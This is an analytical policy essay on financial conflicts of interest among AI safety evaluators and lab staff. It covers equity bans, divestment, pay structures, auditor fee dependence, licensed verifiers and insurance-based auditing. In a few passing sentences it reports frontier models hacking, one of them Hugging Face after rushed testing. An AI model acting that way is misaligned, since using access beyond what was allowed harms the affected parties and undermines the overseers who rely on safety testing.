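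The most direct proposal for AI auditors comes from a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, led by AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. They start from the principle that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but relax it because many experts hold equity in labs and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Under their proposal, lead auditors should own no direct equity in the audited company and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit may keep their equity but should disclose it. For example, someone who recently left a lab could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question.

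This rule is much weaker than the one for financial auditors, which covers the whole team and its superiors. It applies to the person with the most authority, but someone else may have more discretion. In the network test above, a subcontractor with 10,000 shares might decide whether the two successes count, and the lead auditor might see only the final figure. Brundage and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which the lead is a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to check the subcontractor's choices, but the lead may still lack the skill to do so.

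Anthropic completely bans one small group, the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, from holding its stock. They have no equity in the company, don't share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's 2026 announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined them. The trust gets its power over the board from a special class of stock that carries only a very small financial claim, as the company's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

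The trustees can therefore press for a costly delay to a model without losing money themselves. But they don't test models, and the directors they appoint may own shares. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so people with a financial stake had final control over those powers. The ban removes the trustees' own financial stake, but the reports they receive may still come from people who have one.

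The British government went further with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools to make them safe. The agreement covered the whole industry, so nobody had to predict which lab the taskforce would test first.

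*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), records how the taskforce's chair dealt with holdings in AI companies. Hogarth gave up shares in Anthropic, in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, which the department considered outside the taskforce's scope. Hogarth also arranged to receive no personal gain from a holding in Stability AI, which makes image generators. The sale prices were fixed at June 2023 levels, whenever the sales took place. This was a clever provision, because private shares can take months to sell, and the owner would normally benefit if their value rose in that time. With the price fixed, nothing the taskforce did could make the shares worth more to Hogarth.

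Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope and to give up any direct economic interest in them, except for passive minority stakes held through funds. At first, the public had to take much of this on trust. When a House of Lords committee asked for details, the department's top civil servant replied that the signed agreement was commercially sensitive and offered a summary (Munby 2023). A ban meant to reassure the public works better if its terms are published.

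The UK government doesn't always require appointees to sell their shares. Its terms for another appointee instead froze the person's shareholdings, so that any change needed written permission, and also required recusal. A freeze stops the appointee from trading on what they learn, but they still gain when the frozen shares go up.

### Family, rivals, suppliers and index funds

A ban has to specify which holdings it covers. The table applies three of these rules to an evaluator testing Anthropic's models. It treats the test as if it were a financial audit for the SEC's rule, and as a matter involving a specific company for section 208.

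| Holding | SEC Rule 2-01 | Section 208 | Brundage and colleagues, for a lead auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of Anthropic shares | Not allowed | Allowed, below the $15,000 limit | Not allowed |
| Spouse's $100,000 of Anthropic shares | Not allowed | Sell, step aside or get a waiver | No specific rule |
| $100,000 of a rival's shares | No specific limit | Step aside if the test would affect the rival | No specific rule |
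| $100,000 of a chip supplier's shares | Depends on investment links between the companies | Step aside if the test would affect the supplier | Disclose if the supplier owns part of Anthropic |
| $500,000 index fund with 2% in Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Disclose |

The case for covering a spouse's shares is the easiest to make, because couples usually share their money and evaluators could otherwise transfer their holdings to a husband or wife. Deciding who counts as a spouse is harder. Many people in AI live with partners who work at labs, and section 208 doesn't mention unmarried partners, whereas the SEC's term "spousal equivalent" includes them. A partner's unvested equity is also difficult because the partner can't sell it yet. The SEC's rule makes an allowance for shares that a family member receives as pay, but not for relatives of the audit team or its superiors. Evaluators whose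 partners hold unvested equity would have to work on a different company.

Shares in a rival create the opposite motive. An evaluator of Claude who owned $100,000 of stock in SpaceX, the owner of xAI, would gain $1,000 if a damaging report sent customers to xAI and raised SpaceX's share price by 1%. But the evaluator would lose money if the same report frightened investors away from AI. Readers who knew about the shares couldn't tell whether to suspect the report of being too harsh or too kind, so disclosing them is less useful than disclosing shares in Anthropic.

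The SEC's specific limits don't address rivals, probably because an ordinary audit of one company has little effect on the value of another. But customers compare safety test results, so one company's result can affect the value of its rivals. Hogarth's industry-wide sale and the European ban on working for any provider are therefore better models, and a rule on shares for AI evaluators should also cover the whole industry.

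Chip suppliers such as Nvidia sell to most of the labs, so trouble at a single lab hurts them less. Suppose a supplier earns 5% of its revenue from Anthropic and a bad finding cuts Anthropic's orders by a tenth. The supplier loses 0.5% of its revenue, and if its share price falls by as much, an evaluator with $100,000 of its stock loses $500. A finding that led governments to restrict all large models might cut the share price by 5% and cost the evaluator $5,000.

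Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips and also own part of it. The SEC's rule bars an auditor from owning shares in a company that has significant influence over the client and whose investment in the client is material to that company. Anthropic is large enough that both Amazon and Google might meet this test. An evaluator can't be expected to work that out alone, so an evaluation group would do better to publish a list of companies whose shares its staff may not own.

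Most evaluators are likely to hold an index fund. If someone has $500,000 in a broad fund with 2% of its money in Anthropic, their exposure is $10,000, and a 5% fall in Anthropic's price would cost them $500. The SEC's rule would forbid an auditor from holding the same $10,000 directly, but allows it through a diversified fund as long as the auditor and their family own no more than 5% of the fund. The difference is reasonable, because an investor in the fund can't choose to hold more Anthropic stock or sell it before bad news.

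The answer changes for a narrower fund. Someone with $500,000 in an AI fund that holds 20% of its assets in Anthropic has $100,000 of exposure to the company. The SEC's rule treats a 20% position as a direct investment if the fund isn't legally diversified, and an official with that holding would be far over the $50,000 limit for sector funds.

Even a broad fund may expose its owner to more risk than the 2% figure reflects. If companies that depend on AI make up 30% of the fund, and an alarming report on Claude lowers all of their share prices by 5%, the owner loses $7,500. That is close to the $8,300 expected loss from a bad finding for someone with 10,000 Anthropic shares, although a fall across the whole industry is much less likely. A rule that counted this exposure would disqualify almost everyone with a pension invested in shares.

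## The case for letting lab safety staff keep equity

People who read a safety report from a lab such as Anthropic know that the lab pays the researchers who wrote it, so they can allow for bias without knowing what anyone owns. Similarly, an ordinary company's own accountants may hold its shares, while the outside firm that checks the accounts faces strict rules on shareholding. The argument is that safety staff don't need to sell their equity if someone without a stake checks their work.

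This defence is only as good as the outside check, which is still weak in AI. The auditors promised under the White House Accord will depend heavily on insiders, who choose the tests, run them and keep the records. If a researcher with shares decided against an awkward test, the auditor would have to notice that the test was missing. Executives may also approve a release before any outsider has reported, with the staff's findings as their main evidence.

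### The debate over Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. Carlsmith also acknowledged that holding equity could make someone less willing to push for changes that hurt the company commercially, and planned to stay financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic or seeing its equity lose value.

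In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter called Adam objected that anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure that an unfavourable conclusion wouldn't cost them a huge sum. Adam thought that people who influence risk assessments at labs would ideally sell their other AI stocks too, but considered those a smaller problem because staff have much more influence over their own company's value than over any other company's.

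Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that it was worse for leaders, who have more equity and influence. But Carlsmith thought the money was too much to turn down casually, because it could go to charity, support a family or pay for independent work later. Carlsmith acknowledged that some of these reasons were selfish, and decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if the role or the situation changed. The weakness of this plan is that by then the equity may already have affected Carlsmith's judgement, and may be worth far more.

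The two then came to the question of whether safety evaluators in particular should go without equity. Carlsmith distinguished four policies:

1. Labs pay all their staff in cash.
2. Labs pay only safety staff in cash, but keep their total pay comparable with everyone else's.
3. Labs pay safety staff substantially less than other staff.
4. Labs change nothing, but safety staff face informal pressure to give up their equity.

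Carlsmith's main worry was that lower pay would make safety work less attractive to researchers who care about both safety and money. Another commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. If $350,000 of that were salary, losing the rest would be a 36% pay cut, which is large enough for this worry to matter. A researcher could avoid the cut by moving to a team that makes models more capable, leaving the lab with one fewer person checking its models.

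This is a strong objection to the third and fourth policies, but a much weaker one to the second, which is the one Carlsmith took Adam to be proposing. The second policy would still be expensive for the lab, which can grant shares more easily than it can find cash, and staff who expect the share price to soar would still feel they were losing out.

An Anthropic employee who holds equity doubted that it mattered much. The employee had argued inside the company for commercially costly decisions and couldn't recall ever thinking about the share price while doing so. Friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job seemed to the employee to be far larger sources of bias. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing an effect is poor evidence that there isn't one. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe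 the assurance.

Another reader thought that anyone whose judgement money could sway was the wrong person for the job. One reply pointed out that few safety decisions look like a choice between money and human survival, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise in ambiguous cases.

The hardest decision would be whether to stop building advanced AI. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. An employee whose 10,000 shares are worth $830,000 could lose most of that if it did. Equity might affect the advice staff give about that decision even if it has little effect on routine tests.

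### Warnings that cost the speaker money

As the earlier comparison of two evaluators showed, a warning is more believable from someone who loses money by giving it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought this advantage applied mostly inside the company. Colleagues know what the speaker's shares are worth and hold the same shares, so the speaker can ask them to accept a loss that everyone will bear. Outsiders find it harder to tell what is in a company's interest. Many believe that talk of extinction is good for business, so they see a shareholder's warning as advertising.

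Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how much this suspicion matters. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon quit in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors weren't acting responsibly. Coxon wrote in the resignation post that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt".

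New employees at Anthropic must stay six months before any stock vests, and Coxon left after four, Axios' *Scoop* reported. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. Other researchers had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but after years of work and presumably with vested stock.

Coxon did keep equity in OpenAI, and a warning about Anthropic alone might have raised the value of that stake by sending customers to OpenAI. But Coxon warned about the whole industry, which probably went against this interest too. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it has little bearing on whether Coxon was right. Coxon told Axios they had seen no case in which Anthropic compromised safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

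Some people speak out without leaving. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models behave as intended), publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He did so about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. His case shows that lab employment doesn't silence everyone, though we can't tell from it how many others kept quiet.

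Equity adds credibility only to warnings, which are probably a minority of reports. It makes reassuring reports less convincing, so a lab that wants people to believe its reassurances should prefer authors without shares.

### The price of objecting

The risk of losing the job may put more financial pressure on an employee than the expected loss from a bad finding, which was $8,300 in the earlier example. A researcher might have joined Anthropic a year ago, when its shares were worth $25, with a promise of 10,000 shares over four years. At $83 a share, the 7,500 that haven't vested are worth $622,500. A new employer might match the original package of $62,500 in equity a year, or $187,500 over the three remaining years. Dismissal would therefore cost the researcher $435,000. If objecting to a release raised the chance of dismissal by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $8,700.

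The $25 price is invented, but in general, the faster a lab grows, the more its staff lose by leaving. Coxon left early, before this potential loss had much time to grow. A colleague with three years of unvested grants would have had to give up much more to do the same.

Departing OpenAI employees could once lose equity that had already vested. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that this could happen to those who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

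Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and denied having known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, and dropped that promise from its standard exit papers.

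OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but a threat alone can keep people quiet. Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith criticised while noting that the company had discontinued them and no longer enforced the old ones. Letting safety staff keep equity is much easier to defend if the company can't use it to punish them for speaking.

Former staff can keep a financial stake long after they stop wanting one. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that AI labs were tremendously overvalued, but still had $700,000 of the company's equity. If someone in that position joined an outside evaluator, they would have a conflict of interest even if they wanted to sell.

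### Equity pledged to charity

Many lab employees plan to give away much of their equity. The Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give half of theirs to charity. According to the same employee, Anthropic matches donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter.

Like the founders with their pledges, these donors still want the share price to rise, and the company's match adds to the amount at stake. Suppose an early employee with 10,000 shares pledges half, and the match also depends on the share price. The employee keeps 5,000 shares, and charities will receive the value of 20,000, including the match. If the price falls 5%, the employee loses $20,750 instead of $41,500, but the charities lose $83,000.

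The pledge weakens an employee's incentive to protect the share price only if they value a dollar for charity at less than 25 cents of their own money. If they value it at more, the pledge strengthens the incentive, because the match puts so much extra charitable money at stake. People who pledge half of their wealth are likely to value it at more.

The employee accepted that pledged shares are a source of bias, but argued that their own shares made little difference. Colleagues at Anthropic hold vastly more equity and intend to give to similar causes, so even without owning any shares, the employee would have almost as strong a charitable reason to want the company to succeed. If that is right, a ban on personal holdings would leave most of the incentive in place for this group. It also means dozens of safety staff may share the same bias, and having them check each other's work wouldn't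 remove it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, disclosed a family version of this conflict before joining Anthropic's staff. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and used to work at OpenAI. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. Karnofsky was then considering work on safety standards for AI companies, and regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if the other person might not know about it. He also considered advising without formal power, or staying out of the field.

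This was more thorough than most disclosures, since it covered a spouse, a rival company and the terms of the pledge. But the people in those meetings still couldn't tell how much money was involved, and the unpledged part of a founder's stake can be very large. If Dario Amodei's reported fortune of $15.5 billion is mostly Anthropic stock, the 20% left after a similar pledge would be worth about $3.1 billion, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost him about $155 million. Karnofsky's position arguably became simpler after he joined Anthropic, because listeners who might have thought an outside adviser on industry standards was neutral would know that an employee isn't.

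Selling shares meant for charity does more to reduce a conflict of interest than pledging them. An employee could give shares to a charitable fund that sells them as soon as it can and invests the proceeds elsewhere. After the sale, a bad finding about Claude would no longer reduce the donation. But donors would give up any further rise in the share price, which many of them are hoping for.

### Pay that keeps staff but weakens the incentive

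Labs could keep safety jobs attractive while tying less of the pay to the share price. The table uses the earlier example of the researcher who joined a year ago with $250,000 of equity over four years. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a broad index fund has risen 20% since then and has 2% of its money in Anthropic, and that a new employer would again offer $62,500 a year.

| Form of pay | Value now, including pay still to come | Loss if Anthropic's shares fall 5% | Loss from dismissal |
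|---|---|---|---|
| Shares promised at the start, vesting over four years | $830,000 | $41,500 | $435,000 |
| Cash, $62,500 a year | $250,000 | None | None |
| Index fund promised at the start, vesting over four years | $300,000 | $300 | $37,500 |
| $62,500 of new shares each year, owned at once but locked for five years | $395,000 | $10,375 | None |

Paying the people who sign off on safety in cash removes both pressures, but they might refuse it because, in the first column, their colleagues with shares have done better by $580,000. A lab could offer extra cash to make up for the lost chance of a windfall, and someone like Ho, who thinks the shares are overpriced, might be happy to take cash. The lab could cheat by paying bonuses that depend on its revenue, or by giving the formal sign-off to one person paid in cash while shareholders make the real decisions. Staff could also spend their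 cash on the company's shares, so the policy needs a rule against buying them.

No frontier lab has announced such a policy for its safety staff, although Anthropic applies the principle to its trustees. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman has no equity in OpenAI either, and that he said "then it falls" of a possible drop in its share price. But OpenAI executives reportedly hurried the testing of a model before it hacked Hugging Face. Competition, ambition and other leaders' shares can still create pressure to rush when the chief executive has no equity.

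If staff must wait years to sell their shares, a flaw they hide is more likely to be discovered before they can sell. In one hypothetical case, disclosing a flaw today would lower the share price by 5%. If staff hide it, there is a 10% chance each year that it is discovered anyway and lowers the price by 15%. Someone who can sell after one year loses 1.5% on average by hiding the flaw, which is less than the 5% loss from disclosing it. Over four years the average loss from hiding it rises to 5.2%, so disclosing it is better financially.

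The delay should apply to selling the shares, not to owning them, because a longer vesting schedule would make it even more expensive to quit. Staff could get around the delay by borrowing against their shares or betting on a fall in the price, unless the lab prohibited both. A delay also has little effect on people who expect AI to transform or destroy the world within a few years, an unusually common belief in this profession. Labs already use vesting and lock-ups, but these end on fixed dates regardless of what happens to the models.

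A clawback lets the company take back pay from someone who concealed a serious risk. If they had a 20% chance of being discovered and stood to lose $500,000, concealment would cost them $100,000 on average, far more than the $8,300 an honest report costs. A clawback wouldn't deter an evaluator who avoids running the test, since they have nothing to conceal. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover certain bonuses from executives after accounting errors, but hiding a dangerous test result wouldn't trigger those rules, and no frontier lab has announced an equivalent for safety.

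The OpenAI dispute also shows why it matters who controls a clawback. A company that can cancel someone's equity for hiding a risk might also do so to punish someone for disclosing one. An outside body should therefore decide what counts as concealment, and the contract should explicitly protect people who report a danger to the board or a regulator.

An index fund is the best compromise for most safety staff. Their savings still grow with the market, and they would lose only $300 if Anthropic's shares fell 5%, but the fund doesn't protect them if trouble at one lab drags down the whole industry. Carlsmith, who already owned other AI-related stocks, noted that these can create a similar but less direct conflict. A lab could undermine the arrangement by choosing a fund full of AI companies, and staff could undermine it by buying the lab's shares separately. The lab would also have to buy the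 fund with cash, which may be why no lab has announced such a plan.

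## The case that who pays the auditor matters more than who owns shares

Paying a lab's researchers in cash or having them hold index funds instead of its shares can keep their finances from depending on its share price. Neither measure removes an outside auditor's dependence on the lab's fees. An auditor could ban its staff from owning AI stocks and still need Anthropic to hire it, pay it, give it access to the models and hire it again next year. On this view, a ban on holdings leaves the main incentive in place.

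*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes this argument about private firms that would certify AI developers. A firm that depends on repeat business from the developers it certifies has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find one that is. Competition, which is supposed to improve the checks, then rewards the most lenient firm. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees the same conflict in the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

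### Comparing the two incentives

Whether fees outweigh shares depends on whose money is at stake. Suppose an audit firm has 24 staff and six clients that each pay it $2 million a year, and a damaging report makes the client 10 percentage points more likely to leave. If losing a client means laying off four people, the report raises each employee's risk of losing their job by 1.7 percentage points. An employee who would lose $175,000 in pay while looking for work therefore has an expected loss of about $2,900, roughly a third of the $8,300 that the evaluator with 10,000 Anthropic shares stood to lose in the earlier example.

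The firm's owner has far more to lose than the shareholder. If a fifth of the fees is profit, each client is worth $400,000 a year to the owner, and the damaging report costs the owner $40,000 a year on average. Over three years that comes to $120,000, more than 14 times the shareholder's $8,300.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that the argument is right about the people who run an audit firm and doubtful about their employees. Owners have more influence, since they agree the scope, decide how many weeks a test gets and approve the final wording. Fee dependence is also harder to work around than share ownership. As with FrontierMath, recusal can't help, because everyone in the firm depends on the same clients.

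Even if who pays the auditor matters more, rules can deal with both problems. American accountants, for example, may not own an audit client's shares or charge a fee that depends on what they find. Ranking the two problems would matter if a regulator could fix only one. But selling listed shares is easy, while changing who pays auditors takes a law or a new institution, so the size of the fee problem is no reason to delay dealing with share ownership.

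### Limits on income from one client

One remedy lets the company keep paying its auditor but limits how much of the auditor's income can come from any one client. Under the international ethics code for accountants, if a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's annual fees for two years running, an outside accountant must review the audit, and after five years the firm normally has to resign. Britain's standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10% of the firm's annual fees.

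Frontier AI has too few companies for a specialist auditor to meet the 10% and 15% limits. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the White House Accord, at equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each and breach both limits. If the fees were unequal, the largest client would supply an even greater share. With equal fees, the auditor would need seven clients to get below 15% and ten to get down to 10%.

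No auditor is likely to win all six companies as clients anyway. If three specialist firms had two clients each, every client would supply half of its auditor's income. More competition among auditors would make each of them more dependent on each client.

An auditor can reduce its dependence on any one client by taking on other work. If six clients each pay it $2 million, it needs another $1.33 million of income to meet the 15% limit and $8 million to meet the 10% limit. A big accounting firm would already meet both, so strict limits would push the work away from the specialists who know most about frontier models.

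An auditor can also meet a limit on revenue from any one client and still lack independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the collapsed energy company Enron as a warning, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked problems rather than upset a valuable client. Yet Enron supplied only around 1% of Andersen's revenue. The partner who runs a large account can depend on it even when the firm doesn't, so a limit would have to cover the office or team as well. And an auditor with ten equal AI clients could survive losing any one of them, but not getting a reputation for harshness among all ten.

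For AI, a breach should probably lead to a review by a second auditor instead of a ban, which would leave hardly any specialists.

### Other business between labs and auditors

The audit fee may be the smallest part of an auditor's relationship with its client. Andersen also earned millions from Enron for consulting. The large accounting firms both sell and use AI labs' products. PwC agreed in May 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 staff.

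These deals create different conflicts. A reseller earns more when the lab sells more, so an unfavorable safety report would hurt its sales. A customer has less reason to protect the lab, although a firm that relies on Claude for its daily work would suffer if a safety finding took Claude off the market. The SEC's independence rule for financial auditors makes a similar distinction. It bars direct business relationships with an audit client but lets the auditor buy the client's products as an ordinary consumer. The Accord has no such rule, so a company could name its own reseller as its safety auditor.

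Labs can also invest in the firms that test them. A testing firm 10% owned by a lab has to please the lab as a shareholder as well as a client, and its founders may hope the lab will buy the rest. Rival labs would also have a reason to distrust the firm, since its tests reveal their weaknesses.

One person can have ties to both a lab and a tester even if neither company owns any part of the other. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, to its board and then made him chair of its safety and security committee. Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, which Brundage and colleagues list among the specialists in testing models' safeguards. Someone with both roles might have to review a report by a firm they partly own. They could step aside from that review, but a rival lab might still worry about being tested by a firm with ties to an OpenAI director.

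### Who chooses, who pays and who can dismiss the auditor

In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to the audited company paying its own auditor: payment by insurers, a common fund run by a regulator, payment by business customers in high-stakes industries, or an industry-wide levy. The paper gives most attention to insurers and regulators, because they have a stronger interest in accurate results, but recommends none of these until there is better evidence. Its contributors include people from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which might gain business if insurance became compulsory.

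The table sets out the main models. In most of them, the labs still supply the money. The models differ more in who can replace an auditor after a bad report.

| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Licensed verifiers | The lab, from a list of licensed firms | The lab | The lab; the government can also revoke the licence |
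| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the lab chooses | The insurer, out of the lab's premiums | The insurer; the lab can also change insurer |
| Common fund | The fund | The labs, through contributions | The fund |
| Assignment by a public body | The public body | Taxpayers, the industry or both | The public body |
| Donations | The evaluator offers and the lab agrees | Donors | The lab can end access; donors can stop giving |

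Having customers pay for audits looks like a weak safeguard against the worst risks. Weil discusses Underwriters Laboratories, which charges manufacturers for its services and whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. A bank that paid for an audit of Claude would care whether the model leaked the bank's data, but would have much less reason to care whether it helped a stranger attack a hospital.

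### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would keep the lab as the auditor's client. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill because the public learned about hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only when the companies chose to disclose it. They want licensed experts outside the labs to check whether safety measures work, and they expect this market to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. They don't discuss who would pay these experts. Freedman runs Fathom, which has drafted model legislation for the same approach.

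The bill requires a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer can't use an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or make any payment depend on the result. A lab therefore couldn't hire a testing firm it partly owned. But this ban applies to the auditing organisation and doesn't mention its staff, whose conflicts the audit report only has to describe. An employee with 10,000 of the developer's shares could apparently work on the audit if the report disclosed the shareholding.

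The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety framework is good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't keep a bad report from officials. The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to write detailed conflict-of-interest rules. These would have to make verifiers report where their money comes from and check that their staff and leaders are independent of the AI industry. The rules would also cover subcontractors, whom Brundage and colleagues would allow to keep their shares.

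The bill sets no limit on how much of a verifier's income may come from one developer, and it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier whose report it disliked. To get a licence, a verifier must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. Regulations that nobody has written would determine whether a firm could do so if all its fees came from four labs. The bill would also require Congress's spending watchdog to report every year on threats to verifiers' independence, which suggests that its drafters expect such threats.

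The risk of losing its licence would deter a verifier from being lenient. The government must revoke the licence if models the firm verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the firm had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes. Fathom has this kind of penalty in mind when it describes competing verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes. Yet the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue. They would have to prove wilful misconduct, so a verifier that was merely careless would owe them nothing, though it might go out of business.

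Weil also objects that a government with enough expertise to spot lenient verifiers would have little need to outsource verification. This overstates how much expertise supervision requires. The bill lets officials order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and repeating one report in ten takes far fewer experts than writing all of them.

Most of the state schemes that Weil describes have the same weakness, because developers would typically choose and pay the verifier. California's SB 813, which failed, would also have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards, making an easy pass more valuable. Connecticut has passed a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a commission to study the idea. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing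 new duties on AI developers over third-party auditing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A state therefore probably couldn't fill the gap by imposing a stricter fee rule on developers.

### Making an insurer the client

Weil would have the auditor answer to someone who loses money when the audit is wrong. The proposal works in five steps:

1. The law requires each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance.
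2. The developer chooses an insurer and pays the premium.
3. The insurer assesses the developer's models and practices, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator.
4. The insurer sets the price and can demand safety improvements as a condition of cover.
5. If the developer's AI harms other people, the insurer pays their claims up to the policy's limit.

An insurer loses money when an evaluator falsely reassures it, so it has a reason to hire careful evaluators and keep them. It also gains when risk falls after it has sold the policy. The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a fellow, gives the example of car insurers that offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive.

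The incentive is strongest for harms that the insurer can afford to pay for. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion. A flaw with a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage has an expected cost to the insurer of $10 million. Another flaw has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected cost to society is $1 billion, 100 times the first flaw's, but its expected cost to the insurer is only $1 million because the policy pays no more than $1 billion. An insurer that considered only claims would put more effort into preventing the smaller danger.

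Weil accepts that insurance can't price extreme risks and wants public oversight of them. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Another suggestion is to make every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American law does with nuclear reactor operators. Weil also argues that many precautions, such as better containment during tests, reduce both extreme risks and the risks that insurance can price.

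The developer still has some control because it chooses the insurer. If five insurers' estimates of expected claims range from $10 million to $30 million and average $20 million, the developer will probably buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate. Experienced insurers allow for this by adding a margin. An insurer that keeps estimating too low will eventually lose money, while a lenient auditor faces no comparable loss.

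A more practical problem is that insurers may not sell the insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers are excluding AI from their policies and lack the data on past losses needed to set prices. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. But those insurers had chosen to enter the market. If the law required cover that no insurer would sell, the government would have to stop frontier development, lower the requirement or provide the insurance itself. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. It also wants governments to license verifiers, so insurance and licensing may work better together than as alternatives.

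### Assignment by a public body or a common fund

A public body, rather than the lab, could choose the auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and finance. Auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want the company to choose them again. Auditors appointed by a public body also want more work, but they get it by satisfying a body that wants thorough audits. Researchers tested a version of this idea with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

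Stein and colleagues recommend that governments be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle audits of governance and security under public oversight, funded by both taxes and industry fees. The study describes who does what in each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement catches the most problems. ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, goes further and wants the government to examine every covered developer from the start, possibly with private verifiers as a supplement.

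The American government has little capacity for this now. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models systematically. Public appointment prevents a lab from firing its testers, but it exposes them to political pressure. Officials may want a national company to succeed or have a political quarrel with another, and a minister may be able to fire a tester.

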